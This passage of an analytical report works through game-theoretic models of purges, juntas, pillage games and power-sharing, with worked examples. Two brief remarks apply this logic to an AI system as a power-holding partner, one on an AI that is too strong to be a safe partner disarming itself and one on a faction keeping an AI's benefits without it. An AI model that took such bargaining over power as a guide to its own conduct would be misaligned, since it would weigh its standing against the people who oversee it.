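If the strongest officer's power rises from 21 to 40 and the others' power stays the same, he still cannot win alone, because the others have 47 together. But he can now overpower Officers 2 and 20 combined, so they would not be safe with him. The coalition {10, 15, 20} has 45, which narrowly beats the other two's 42, and it would last. The strongest officer goes from nearly half of the pie to nothing. Officer 2 also loses his place, though his own power has not changed, because he was needed only to help Officer 20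 outweigh the strongest officer.

Acemoglu and colleagues give these two cases. By this report's own calculation, which again leaves out exact boundaries, the strongest officer switches between surviving and being eliminated more than once as his strength increases.

| Power of the strongest officer | Who rules | His share of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | He and Officers 2 and 20 | 48 to 50 percent |
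| 22 to 43 | {10, 15, 20} | Nothing |
| 43 to 47 | All five | 48 to 50 percent |
| Above 47 | He alone | Everything |

When the strongest officer's power is between 43 and 47, he keeps his place because only the other four officers together are strong enough to purge him. Officer 2 refuses to join them because he can foresee that Officers 10, 15 and 20 would purge him next. The strongest officer has to double his power to get back roughly the share he had when it was 21.

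Under majority rule, suppose the strongest player is weaker than all the others combined, but stronger than all the others combined without the weakest. Then he is in the ruling coalition only if the whole group is self-enforcing. He is too weak to rule alone, and no smaller group that included him would last because he could overpower its other members. For a threshold α other than one half, both combined strengths have to be multiplied by α/(1 − α).

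Officer 10 meets this condition in both {3, 4, 5, 10} and {2, 3, 6, 10}. In the first group, the other three have a combined power of 12, or 9 without the weakest. They are safe from each other, so they remove him. In the second group, the other three have 11, or 9 without the weakest, but Officers 2 and 3 cannot trust Officer 6, so everyone stays. Officer 10's survival depends on how power is distributed among the others, which he may not control.

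A player who is too strong to be a safe partner might do better by giving up some of his power. In a 2009 example from the same three economists, a player with power 7.5 faces three officers with powers 3, 4 and 5, and they purge him. If he reduces his power to between 4 and 5, the ruling coalition consists of him and Officers 3 and 4, and excludes Officer 5. At 4.5, for example, he gets 39 percent of the pie instead of nothing.

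The other players must see him give up his weapons, and he must not be able to get them back quickly. If he could, he would still be a player with power 7.5, with part of it hidden. Disarming is useful because it changes what he can do, so nobody has to trust a promise. The same logic could apply to an AI system that is too strong to be a safe partner.

Disarming also does not work for everyone at once. After the newcomer has reduced his power to 4.5, Officer 5 could save himself by reducing his own to 4.4, and the newcomer would then lose his place (this report's own calculation). The game has no stage in which players choose their power, so it does not determine where such a contest would end.

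Acemoglu and colleagues also let players transfer power to one another. Suppose that under majority rule the whole group is self-enforcing, and that the weakest subgroup able to win has at least three members. They prove that this subgroup can redistribute power among its members so that it becomes self-enforcing and each gets a larger share of the pie.

In the stable group {2, 3, 6, 10}, for example, Officers 2, 3 and 6 are strong enough to purge Officer 10, but they hold back because Officer 6 would dominate afterwards. If Officer 6 gives 0.4 of his power to each of the other two, their powers become 2.4, 3.4 and 5.2. He can no longer overpower them, so the three can purge Officer 10 safely. Officer 6's share of the pie rises from 29 to 47 percent even though he gave up some power. Officer 2's share rises from 10 to 22 percent and Officer 3's from 14 to 31 percent (this report's own calculation).

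The four officers stay together only if they cannot transfer troops, which seriously qualifies the stability results. Unlike a promise of money, a regiment is hard to take back once it has changed commanders. How far real officers can transfer troops depends on whether soldiers obey whoever holds the post or remain loyal to a particular man.

The disadvantage of strength also depends on how the winners divide the gains. Players look for weak partners because the members of a ruling coalition share in proportion to power. If they shared equally, Officer 20 would get a third in either {2, 20, 21} or {10, 15, 20} and would have no reason to prefer the weaker group. The dissertation *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that sharing rules can in general cause disagreement.

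### How precisely must the players know each other's power?

One objection is that no general knows whether a colleague's power is 21 or 23, so predictions that depend on the difference are worthless. Gehlbach and colleagues list limited and unequal information among the features that any realistic model of authoritarian politics must recognise. The proof that small changes do not alter the outcome only partly answers the objection, because it does not establish how small the changes must be.

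How precisely power must be measured varies a great deal between examples. In {3, 4, 5, 10}, a rough estimate is enough, because the other three would purge the strongest officer if his power were anything between 5 and 12. In the group of five, his exclusion is equally secure, since it holds from 22 to 43, but an error of 5 percent would be enough to reverse his inclusion at 21. The finding that strength can lead to a player's exclusion is therefore less sensitive to measurement error than the prediction that {2, 20, 21} would rule.

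The results on size are similar. Seven officers can differ quite a lot in strength and still all stay. But when a group of ten shrinks to seven, which three go depends on the exact ranking of people who are almost equally strong, so an outsider could hardly predict who they will be.

Precise measures of power matter more as groups grow. Twenty officers can form about a million coalitions. If the officers' average power is 1, the coalitions' totals all lie between 0 and 20, so neighbouring totals are on average only about 0.00002 apart (this report's own calculation). Many comparisons between totals don't affect who rules, but there are so many that the margins in those that do can be very small.

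When members have exactly equal power, a pair is stable under majority rule, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on instead of 1, 3, 7 and 15 (this report's own calculation). To handle such ties, Egorov and Sonin call a group stable only if it remains so after almost any small shock to its members' powers. Under this definition, equal groups are stable exactly when their size is 2^k − 1. The definition does not suit a committee whose members have one vote each, because small shocks do not change an equality set by the rules.

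Players who know they might be wrong may also choose differently from players who are certain. In their 2006 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues left for future work which coalitions would form if powers could change slightly afterwards, and how much members would give up to make a coalition more robust by including people whose votes they did not need.

In the group of five, Officer 20 gets 46.5 percent of the pie in {2, 20, 21} and 44.4 percent in {10, 15, 20}. In the first coalition, he loses everything if the strongest man turns out to have more than 22. In the second, Officer 20 is the strongest, but the other two together are comfortably stronger than he is. If he cares only about his expected share and regards the second coalition as safe, he should choose it if he thinks the chance of losing everything in the first is above about 4.4 percent (this report's own calculation). Officers 2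 and 21 cannot win without him, so even this small doubt would be enough to stop the predicted coalition from forming.

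## Why coalitions of two break up and when they hold

Suppose two officers have powers 3 and 2. Under majority rule, a purge needs votes with a combined power of more than 2.5, so the stronger officer, Officer 3, can pass one alone. If he is randomly chosen to propose first, he proposes to rule alone and votes yes. If Officer 2 is chosen first, the most he can do is propose that both stay. His own vote is too weak to pass this, and Officer 3 votes no because he proposes next. Officer 3 then purges Officer 2 and raises his share of the pie from 60 to 100 percent, minus a tiny loss from the purge.

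A coalition of two players with unequal power is not self-enforcing. If their powers are a and b, and a is larger, then a is more than half of a + b, so the stronger player can win alone. In {3, 4, 5}, by contrast, the strongest officer needs an ally because 5 is less than half of 12.

Acemoglu and colleagues infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. That follows for real juntas only if a slight advantage is enough to win, as it is under majority rule.

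The model gives the same answer for powers of 51 and 49 as for powers of 99 and 1. In the first case, the stronger partner stands to gain nearly half of the pie but has almost no margin for error, while in the second he is sure to win but gains next to nothing. Two changes to the model separate these cases. Requiring a larger advantage protects a partner who is nearly as strong as the stronger one, and counting what a partner contributes protects one who is much weaker.

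### How much stronger can one partner safely be?

For a general threshold α, the stronger player can purge the weaker when

a > α(a + b), which is the same as a/b > α/(1 − α).

The pair is therefore self-enforcing exactly when the stronger player has at most a share α of their combined power. The weaker player can never carry out a purge, because he has less than half the power and α is at least 1/2.

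| Threshold α | Largest safe ratio of powers | Smallest safe share for the weaker player | How often a pair holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 percent | Never, except in a tie |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| 2/3 | 2 | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 percent | 80 percent |

(The table is this report's own calculation. The last column assumes that every division of power is equally likely.)

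In a council that follows written rules, α is the majority needed to expel a member. Between armed partners, α measures how much stronger an attacker must be for a strike to succeed. That margin depends on things like walls, guards, early warning, and whether soldiers will fire on men they know.

In a pair, only the weaker player's protection matters, because he could not win an attack on the stronger one. Suppose their powers are 6 and 3 and the weaker player's protection, α, is 0.6. The ratio of their powers is 2, so the weaker player is in danger. He could make himself safe by raising his power from 3 to 4, or by fortifying his house until α reached 2/3 (this report's own calculation). Fortifying may be better, because it doesn't make him more threatening to his partner.

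But α can change from day to day. A general who is safe in his barracks may not be safe on a foreign visit, and his partner can wait until then to move against him. To last for years, a pair needs to be safe at the lowest α likely to occur.

Surprise could let the weaker partner win by striking first. This would mean an α below 1/2, which the elimination game does not allow because two groups with no members in common could then each purge the other. With powers of 55 and 45 and an α of 0.4, for example, either partner could remove the other, so each would have a reason to strike first. The safe ratios in the table apply only where defending is at least as easy as attacking.

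The balance of power may also shift while the partners rule. In Egorov and Sonin's model of a ruling party, the leader's faction grows stronger in every period it holds the leadership. If there are three factions, the other two can vote the leader out before his faction outweighs them both. In a pair, the weaker faction has nobody to vote with, so it cannot stop the shift even though it can foresee it. Suppose the factions' powers are 5 and 4, α is 0.6, and the stronger faction leads and gains 1 in each period. The ratio of their powers rises from 1.25 to 1.5, which is still safe, and then to 1.75, which is not (this report's own calculation).

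### Two equal partners

Under majority rule, a coalition of two lasts only if its members are exactly equal in power. Members are always equal in a body that gives each of them one vote, but two armies would be equal only by coincidence, and one more battalion on either side would end the tie.

Egorov and Sonin give the example of a club of N oligarchs who fill the country's top office by lottery. Whoever gets the office receives material benefits worth R and personal satisfaction worth B, so each member can expect (R + B)/N. Any member can force an open election instead. The candidates would then outbid each other with promises of patronage until the winner had promised away all of R and kept only B. Nobody wants an election as long as (R + B)/N is greater than B, or equivalently

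R/(N − 1) > B.

Every member would also prefer a smaller club, since that improves his chances in the lottery. Egorov and Sonin therefore ask what happens if a majority can expel the rest.

A sole member is safe. In a club of two, neither has a majority, so neither can expel the other. In a club of three, two members can expel the third and are then safe from each other. A club of four lasts because expelling anyone takes three votes, and a club of three would not last. Four members can expel the rest from a club of five, six or seven. In a club of eight, four members are only half, and any larger group that could expel the others would then break up. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time.

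Egorov and Sonin find the same stable sizes, but they list 4, 5 and 6 as unstable just after explaining why 4 is stable. They seem to have meant 5, 6 and 7.

The club also has to be small enough that nobody wants an election. If R is ten times B, the club can have at most ten members, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If R falls to five times B, perhaps because oil prices drop, a club of eight would no longer prefer the lottery to an election (this report's own calculation). A club of two is small enough whenever R is greater than B.

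Elsewhere in their survey, Egorov and Sonin require a stable group to survive small shocks to its members' powers, and so they state that every pair is unstable. Such a shock leaves one of two equal partners slightly more powerful, and under majority rule that partner can then remove the other.

Whether members count equally or differ slightly in power changes every stable size after the first. If they count equally, a stable group of k members can break up any larger group of up to 2k − 1, so the next stable size is 2k. If their powers differ slightly, the strongest k members of a group of 2k have a majority, so the next stable size is 2k + 1. Starting from a single player, pairs are therefore stable and trios unstable in the first case, while trios are stable and pairs unstable in the second.

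In a ruling coalition of two, giving each member one vote lets him veto his own removal. But if one member has more gunmen, the other's veto lasts only as long as the stronger member chooses to respect it, because no court can make him. An equal vote therefore protects the weaker member only if someone else enforces it, such as an outsider whose vote the stronger member will need later.

### When wealth is power

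*Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist J. S. Jordan, introduced pillage games, in which any coalition can rob a weaker one without risk or loss. What players own contributes to their power, so the winners can grow stronger, whereas the winner of a purge in the elimination game does not gain his victim's power.

In the pillage games of Rowat and Kerber's *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (2014), an allocation divides one unit of wealth among the players. A coalition's power never falls when it gains members or wealth, and it rises if every member becomes richer. One allocation *dominates* another if the players who would gain from moving to it are together more powerful, before the move, than those who would lose. Players whose wealth would not change count for neither side.

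A *stable set* is a collection of allocations such that no allocation in it dominates another, and every allocation outside it is dominated by at least one inside.

Suppose that power equals wealth, and that two players own 60 and 40 percent of the total. The richer player can take everything, and the other then has no power to take anything back. If each owns half, neither can rob the other. The stable set for two players therefore contains only the equal split and the two allocations in which one player owns everything.

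With more players, other allocations can be stable too. In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, Jordan (2003) found that the stable set includes equal divisions among a power-of-two number of players, the same sizes as in the oligarchs' club. For three players, Rowat and Kerber also include the allocation in which one player owns half and the other two own a quarter each. If the richest player robbed one of the others while the third stood by, he would own three quarters and could then rob the third as well. If the third player foresees this, he sides with the victim, and the two of them are just strong enough to hold off the richest, a defence that is impossible in a pair because there is no third player.

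Letting power depend on numbers as well as wealth makes no difference to a pair. Rowat and Kerber prove that one player can rob another exactly when he is richer, as long as power is *anonymous*, meaning that it depends on a coalition's size and what its members own, but not on who they are. Each side has only one member, so neither has an advantage in numbers. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) analyses a game in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties, so the richer of two players still takes everything.

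Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, drop anonymity so that the theory can be tested on data. Suppose, for example, that a player's power is his wealth plus a fixed personal strength, which is 0.3 for one player and 0.1 for the other. An equal division of wealth is then no longer safe, because the stronger man has more power. The safe division gives him 40 percent of the wealth and the weaker man 60 percent, so that each has a power of 0.7 (this report's own calculation).

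The balance is as delicate as before, because a small change in either man's wealth lets one of them take everything. Jordan proves that a stable set in his games contains only finitely many allocations. A pair can have a range of safe divisions only if attacking is harder than defending. For example, if power depended only on wealth and a robber needed more than 60 percent of the combined power, every division of wealth between 40–60 and 60–40 would be safe.

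Jordan's assumption that the stronger side can always rob the weaker without losses fits some situations quite well. Rowat and Kerber give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates without a fight. Likewise, the weaker partner in a coalition may resign when both partners know who would win.

Unequal partners may leave each other alone, however, if the result of a fight is uncertain. Suppose the stronger partner has a share s of both the power and the pie. If he fights, he wins the whole pie with probability p and otherwise loses everything. If he cares only about his average payoff, he attacks when p is greater than s. If his chance of winning equals his share of the power, an attack gains him nothing on average, and even a small loss from the fighting itself would deter him. If 60 percent of the power gives him a 90 percent chance of winning, he attacks (this report's own calculation).

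### A partner who is worth keeping

The elimination game also leaves out the possibility that a partner makes the pie larger. Suppose the stronger player would produce 1 if he ruled alone, and the pair together produce Y. (The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own.) If the stronger player has a share s of the power and they divide the pie in proportion to power, he gets sY by keeping his partner and 1 by purging him. He therefore keeps his partner when

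sY ≥ 1.

The partner must raise output by about two-thirds if s is 0.6 (Y ≥ 1.67), but by only about 11 percent if s is 0.9 (Y ≥ 1.11).

A ruler keeps a partner who adds at least as much as he takes. The more dominant the ruler, the less the partner has to add, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share. A partner with 40 percent of the power takes 40 percent of everything, including what the ruler would have produced without him, so he has to contribute a great deal to be worth keeping. A partner with 10 percent takes only a tenth, so he can contribute much less.

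A ruler purges his partner only if he has enough power to do it (his share of power, s, is above α) and would be better off afterwards (s is below 1/Y). With α = 0.6 and Y = 1.25, the partner is in danger when the ruler has between 60 and 80 percent of the power. A partner in that position might be safer if he became weaker, because the ruler no longer gains from a purge once his own share passes 80 percent.

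If Y is at least 1/α, a partner is safe however weak he is. Under majority rule (α = 0.5), this means he has to at least double output, while an α of 0.75 requires him to raise it by only a third.

Damage from the purge itself has a similar effect. If a purge would destroy a tenth of the pie, a ruler with at least 90 percent of the power would leave his partner alone, even if the partner produced nothing.

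All of this assumes that the partner's contribution disappears with him. If he contributes an oil field, the ruler can seize it and keep the whole of Y, so the partner's productivity doesn't protect him. He is safer if he contributes a skill, foreign contacts or the loyalty of troops who would obey nobody else. Even then, he loses that protection if he trains a replacement. A faction that depends on an AI system's work would also have to consider whether it could keep the benefits without the partner.

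How the partners divide output matters too. If they split it equally regardless of power, the weaker one would have to double output for the stronger one to keep him, even if he had only 10 percent of the power. If the stronger partner could set the other's pay, he would keep anyone who produced more than their pay, but the weaker one would then be more like an employee than a partner.

A ruler may have to give his partner resources to make the partner productive, but those resources can also make the partner more powerful. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* studies this problem and gives the example of land. Redistributing land may increase total production, but it may also leave the original owners without the power to compel compensation.

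Suppose a ruler has 90 percent of the power and the pair produce 1.2, so he gets 1.08. If he hands over some land, output rises to 1.7, but his share of the power falls to 60 percent and he gets only 1.02. The partner's payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.68, so the partner could make up the ruler's loss of 0.06 and would promise beforehand to do so. But if α is 0.6, the ruler can no longer threaten to remove the partner once the land has changed hands. The ruler expects the partner to break his promise, so he keeps the land, even though both could have been better off.

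## Patience, past conduct and outsiders who keep a vote

In the elimination game, nobody is paid until the purges are over, so an officer who joins one plot and is purged in the next gets nothing. Real officers collect their share of the oil money while the plotting goes on. An officer who is later purged may therefore have received a large share for a year, and whether joining the plot was worthwhile depends on how much he values the later years of income he lost.

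Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, published the following year, therefore let the game run for ever. In each period the ruling coalition divides one pie in proportion to power and votes on who will rule in the next period, under majority rule. The *discount factor*, written β, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much players care about the future: a pie in the next period is worth β pies now, and a pie in the period after that is worth β². If player i's share of the pie in period t is w(t), his payoff is

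(1 − β) × [w(0) + βw(1) + β²w(2) + …].

Multiplying by 1 − β turns the sum into an average, so a man who gets a quarter of the pie in every period has a payoff of one quarter.

Acemoglu and colleagues also subtract ε from every player's average payoff for each change of ruling coalition. They don't scale ε down, so a single purge is as bad for a player as losing ε of the pie in every period from then on. They therefore need ε to be smaller than any difference a change of coalition could make to a member's share. For officers with powers 3, 4 and 5, ε must be less than about 4 percent of the pie (this report's own calculation).

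The solution concept is *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on who rules now and how far the current round of voting has got. Players therefore ignore how the present rulers came to power and do not punish past conduct.

If players are patient enough, the result is the same as before. The ruling coalition makes at most one purge, in the first period, and the recursive rule determines who survives. In the main version of the model, the rulers can recall someone they have purged. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a separate result for the case in which purged players are killed, and their examples have the same outcome in both cases.

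### How patient must the officers be?

Take {3, 4, 5} again. Officer 3 now has 25 percent of the pie in every period. If he helps Officer 4 purge Officer 5, he gets 3/7 of the pie, or 43 percent, for one period, and then Officer 4 removes him. He joins the plot if

(1 − β) × 3/7 > 3/12,

which means β < 5/12. The other two purges work the same way. (The table is this report's own calculation and ignores ε.)

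| Purge | Weaker partner's share now | His share for one period afterwards | He joins if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 remove 5 | 25 percent | 43 percent | 0.42 |
| 3 and 5 remove 4 | 25 percent | 38 percent | 0.33 |
| 4 and 5 remove 3 | 33 percent | 44 percent | 0.25 |

In each row the cutoff equals the victim's share of the trio's power. Removing a stronger member frees more of the pie, so the other two need more patience to resist doing it.

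Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the officers are very impatient (β close to 0), the junta always ends with one ruler, as Tullock expected. In their example with these same powers, Officers 3 and 4 first remove Officer 5. If Officer 5 speaks first and offers Officer 3 a partnership, Officer 3 refuses because he expects a better offer from Officer 4 in the same period. Officer 4, the second strongest of the three, then removes Officer 3 and rules alone.

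Acemoglu and colleagues call these impatient players "myopic", which is slightly misleading, because Officer 3 knows what will happen to him. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) separates what players take into account from how much they care about it, and uses the discount factor only for the second. He splits that factor into pure impatience, the time until the next opportunity to change things, and the chance that the arrangement breaks down in the meantime.

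The second part matters a lot for a junta. Suppose Officer 3 discounts the future at 10 percent a year and expects the regime to last. For β to fall to 5/12, he would have to believe that Officer 4 will not move against him for nearly nine years (this report's own calculation). If Officer 4 could strike within months, β is close to 1 and Officer 3 refuses. Tullock's process therefore seems to need officers who expect to have very little time left in power, perhaps because they are old or ill, or because the regime is about to fall anyway.

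Patience does not stabilize a pair of unequal players. In {3, 4, 5}, it deters the weaker partner in the plot, whose help is required. In a pair, the stronger player can purge the weaker one without help and gains in every period afterward, so he does it at any β.

If anything, patience makes a stronger partner more dangerous. Suppose a partner with 60 percent of the power would lose one pie, once, by purging the other, and then gain 0.4 of a pie in every later period. At β = 0.5 those gains are worth 0.4 of a pie in total, so he holds back, but at β = 0.9 they are worth 3.6 pies and he attacks (this report's own calculation). The model doesn't show this effect because it treats ε as a loss in every period.

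### When outsiders keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt the junta model to a parliament, where the losers keep their seats, by changing one rule. A proposal now needs support from players who hold more than half of the total power of all the original players, including those outside the ruling coalition.

With powers 3, 4 and 5, the ruling coalition is now {3, 4}. Officer 4 would still like to rule alone, but he needs more than 6 votes and has only 4. Officer 3 votes no because he would be excluded. Officer 5 also votes no, because he would get nothing under either arrangement and every change reduces his payoff by ε. Officer 3 is safe with a stronger partner because officer 5, whom he helped to exclude, can still vote.

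In general, the coalition that forms and stays is the weakest one with a majority of all the power, as Riker predicted. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for very patient and very impatient players, but not for a range of β in between.

| Starting group | If purged players lose their votes | If they keep them |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {3, 4, 5, 10} | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |
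| {2, 4, 7, 10} | {4, 7, 10} | {2, 10} |
| {2, 10, 15, 20, 21} | {2, 20, 21} | {15, 20} |

(The last three entries in the right-hand column are this report's own calculation.)

The coalition in the middle column always has at least as much power as the one on the right, because both need a majority and the democratic rule picks the weakest coalition that has one. Acemoglu and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that dictatorships are more inclusive than democracies, but they warn against reading too much into this, since many dictatorships start from a narrower set of possible rulers. The larger coalition doesn't necessarily contain the smaller one. For example, officer 2 in the third row would rule under the democratic rule but is the one the others purge without it.

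In a coalition of two, an outsider whose power still counts can protect the weaker partner. If the partners have powers a and b, and a is larger, the stronger one cannot act alone as long as the outsider has at least a − b. Partners with 51 and 49 need an outsider with a power of only 2, but partners with 90 and 10 need one with 80, nearly as much as the stronger partner has.

An outsider that strong will want to join the ruling coalition rather than just act as a guard. When three players keep their votes and none has a majority, the weakest winning coalition is always the two weaker players, so the strongest is left out (this report's own calculation). With powers 90, 10 and 81, the coalition is {10, 81}. The weakest player is always in the ruling coalition, but his original partner may be left out.

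Officer 5's protection of Officer 3 is also rather weak. It rests only on his slight dislike of change, which a small bribe paid in advance could outweigh. In the model, his indifference doesn't hurt Officer 3 because an abstention counts as a no. But if votes stand for troops, an Officer 5 who stays in barracks leaves Officer 3 alone against Officer 4, so the outsider has to be willing to fight to protect him.

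The model takes the voting rule as given, which is reasonable for the US Congress but much less so for a junta, where the winners may refuse to count the losers' votes. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) examines why an elite with weak institutions would hold elections and respect the results. In its model, elections are a better way for ruling elites to share power, even though nobody can make commitments and the citizens pose no threat of rebellion. The result holds both for Markov strategies and for strategies that depend on past play, which allow many more ways of sharing power. So outsiders may be able to keep a vote without an enforceable constitution, at least when the elite expects to go on competing for office.

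### Can fear of punishment hold a pair together?

Markov strategies rule out revenge by assumption. Egorov and Sonin regard this as a limitation because Markov games cannot represent path dependence, and history matters a good deal where rulers hold office for life and deposed rulers may return by force. Two partners who remember the past might be able to keep each other honest.

The standard reason for such hope is the *folk theorem*. Under mild conditions, patient players who repeat the same game forever can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on him. They agree on how to behave and punish anyone who departs from the agreement. Fear of this punishment makes each player keep his word without a court.

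Suppose, for instance, that two partners each take half of the pie. Either can grab all of it once, after which they quarrel for ever and each gets a fifth. A partner stays honest if

0.5 ≥ (1 − β) × 1 + β × 0.2,

which requires β to be at least 0.625 (this report's own calculation). Patient partners cooperate here, and the weaker one's ability to make trouble is worth as much as a contract.

Now suppose that the grab is a purge. The stronger partner gets the whole pie from the next period on, which is better than half at any discount factor β. The folk theorem does not apply because the purge removes a player, so the same game is not repeated and the victim cannot retaliate. This argument does not depend on Markov strategies. The whole pie forever is the most any player can get, and the victim cannot reduce it even with a strategy that depends on past conduct.

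Larger groups have survivors who could punish a purge, but they may not want to. The officers in {3, 4, 5, 10} might agree that anyone who joins a purge will be purged next. If Officers 3, 4 and 5 purge Officer 10 anyway, two of them would have to remove the third to punish him, and the weaker of those two would then be alone with the stronger. A patient officer would rather leave the offence unpunished.

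Punishment can work if the victim leaves somebody behind who is strong enough to matter and wants to act. Suppose the stronger partner has a share s of the power, and after a purge the victim's relatives or old regiment have a chance q of overthrowing him in each period, leaving him with nothing. He keeps his partner if

s/(1 − β) ≥ 1/(1 − β(1 − q)).

With s = 0.6 and β = 0.9, a 7 percent chance of overthrow in each period is slightly too low to deter a purge, and 8 percent is enough. With β = 0.5, the chance has to be about 67 percent (this report's own calculation). So patience helps a pair when a purge has lasting consequences. It is unclear whether the avengers would take the risk when their man is already dead.

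### A record of killing

*The Killing Game* (2015), by Egorov and Sonin, studies punishment by people unconnected to the original victim. Two contenders fight for a throne, and the winner decides whether to execute the loser or spare him. A spared loser fights again in the next period. Execution gives the winner a quiet period before the next challenge.

The drawback comes later, when the ruler himself loses. If he has executed a defeated rival before, the new winner may be too frightened to spare him, expecting no mercy if the old ruler regained power. A ruler who has spared his rivals is less frightening to leave alive. The decision to kill therefore depends on what the people involved have done before.

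The trade-off appears in a simplified version where the throne is worth 1 per period, both sides are equally likely to win every fight, and winners spare rulers who have always spared others and execute those who have not. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, a ruler's expected discounted total is 5.5 from always sparing and 3.2 from always executing. At β = 0.5 the totals are 1.5 and 1.7, so executing is better for the ruler. Sparing becomes better once β exceeds about 0.73 (this report's own calculation, which assumes the later winners' behaviour instead of deriving it).

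A ruler's concern for his record is a more promising basis for restraint than a victim's oath, because it does not require the dead victim to act. But it restrains him only if he may later lose to someone who can see that record. A ruler who expects no further challengers has no reason to keep his record clean, and neither does the stronger partner in a pair when nobody else could ever depose him.

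Restraint may also be hard to recover once a ruler has given it up. He no longer has a clean record to protect, so he has less to lose from the next execution. Egorov and Sonin note in their survey that a ruler who executes his predecessors has more to lose if the regime later falls. In another model, they find that repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose. He then puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when he chooses subordinates, which leads to worse decisions. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other in that model.

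### A general test for stability

The junta game and its democratic version differ only in who can force a change. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a theory that covers both, along with constitutions and clubs. They call each possible arrangement a *state*, which determines what everyone gets per period and which groups are strong enough to move society to another state. For a junta, the states are the possible ruling coalitions.

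When players are very patient, they care almost entirely about where a series of changes will end. A state is then stable if no group able to force a change from it unanimously prefers another stable state. This generalizes the recursive rule. A state can survive even when everyone with power would like to leave it, if the alternatives they prefer would not last and would lead to something worse.

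Stable states appear on both sides of the definition, so applying it requires a starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that there is no cycle of states in which a group with enough power always prefers the next state to the current one. With a finite number of states, there must then be at least one that no such group wants to leave, and that state is stable. The procedure then classifies states for which it has already classified every alternative that such a group would prefer, and continues until no states are left.

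One of their examples concerns a monarchy. The elite controls an absolute monarchy, but would prefer a constitutional one, in which it would share power with the middle class. The middle class would have the upper hand there, however, and would go on to full democracy, which is the elite's worst outcome. Suppose the elite gets 2 per period under absolutism, 3 under a constitutional monarchy and 1 under democracy, while the middle class gets 1, 2 and 3. A constitutional monarchy is better than absolutism for both. But the elite would enjoy it for only one period, so it agrees to the reform only if

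(1 − β) × 3 + β × 1 > 2,

which means β < 0.5 (the numbers are this report's own). A patient elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

Patience, which saved Officer 3, here prevents a reform that both sides want. Similarly, a ruler considering whether to give a weak partner some protection has to consider what that partner could demand next, even if both would gain at first.

In the models so far, powers and payoffs change only when the players change them. In *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015) also allow both to change at random. They prove that an equilibrium exists when states and people can be ordered, for example from most repressive to most free, and preferences follow that order, meaning that if one person gains from a move towards freedom, everyone further along in that direction gains too. They also give conditions under which the equilibrium is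 unique, and apply the theory to political rights and repression in a society threatened by extremist groups.

Coalitions of officers usually can't be ordered this way. There is no scale that all three officers would recognise on which {3, 4} ranks above or below {3, 5}. So the theorems don't carry over directly to purges, although the problem they address does arise there.

Suppose that in each period there is a chance h that Officer 5 becomes strong enough to rule alone. If Officer 3 waits, he gets a quarter of the pie each period until that happens. If he helps Officer 4 remove Officer 5, he gets 3/7 of the pie, but only once. The risk of losing his share has the same effect as extra impatience, and he joins the plot when β(1 − h) is below 5/12. At β = 0.9, h has to exceed 54 percent (this report's own calculation). Officer 3 can therefore leave Officer 5 in place for quite a long time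 as the threat grows, because Officer 4, the only man who could help remove him, is just as dangerous to Officer 3.

### If agreements were binding

In Heitzig's model, players can make agreements that bind them for as long as the agreements are in force. His running example is a group of countries that link their carbon markets. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it, and its members share the surplus it creates. In one version of the model, members can cancel an agreement only if everyone affected agrees, while in the other a single member can cancel it. Cancelling an agreement also ends every wider agreement built on it.

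He proves that an agreement covering everybody, once reached, lasts at every discount factor, even if any member can leave. Unlike the stability results for juntas, this result does not require patient players.

Reaching full agreement is harder. Players are certain to reach it when β is small or when there are only three of them. They also reach it at any β if each player's possible gain from holding out for a different division is small compared with his share of the benefit from full cooperation. Otherwise they might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Under an earlier and weaker definition of a worthwhile move, Heitzig found a four-player case at β = 0.5 in which two pairs kept forming and breaking up in turn. Each player preferred some version of the full agreement to this cycle, but whoever was doing well at the moment refused to sign on the current terms. It is not known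 whether random cycles can happen under his present definition.

Patience tends to make an officer more reluctant to join a plot, but it makes a negotiator more willing to wait for better terms. Heitzig points out that β is close to 1 when the parties use automated negotiators that can exchange offers within seconds, and full agreement is harder to reach in this case.

None of these difficulties arises with two players. Heitzig shows that the process either settles on full agreement or cycles among lesser arrangements, and two players have only one lesser arrangement, which is no agreement. They therefore have nothing to cycle through, so they sign and stay (this report's inference from his results). The stronger partner stays because by leaving he would lose his share of the surplus without gaining the other's. The weaker partner survives the end of the agreement with everything he had before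 it, but in a junta he does not, so a right to leave helps him little there.

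## Rulers, partners and the threat of removal

In the elimination game, everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and the stronger side always wins. In real regimes, generals misjudge each other, rulers hide what they are doing, and some coups fail. Four models of power-sharing allow for some of this. Each has a ruler and one or more partners who might remove him or desert him when he needs them. The weaker side therefore has some chance of doing harm, unlike the weaker of two officers in the elimination game.

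### A ruler who grows stronger in secret

In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), a ruler governs with a ruling coalition. He can use his position to gain power at its members' expense, for instance by filling the secret police with his own men, and they can threaten a coup to discourage him. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, the difficulty arises because the partners have imperfect information about what the ruler does and he also cannot commit to leaving their power alone.

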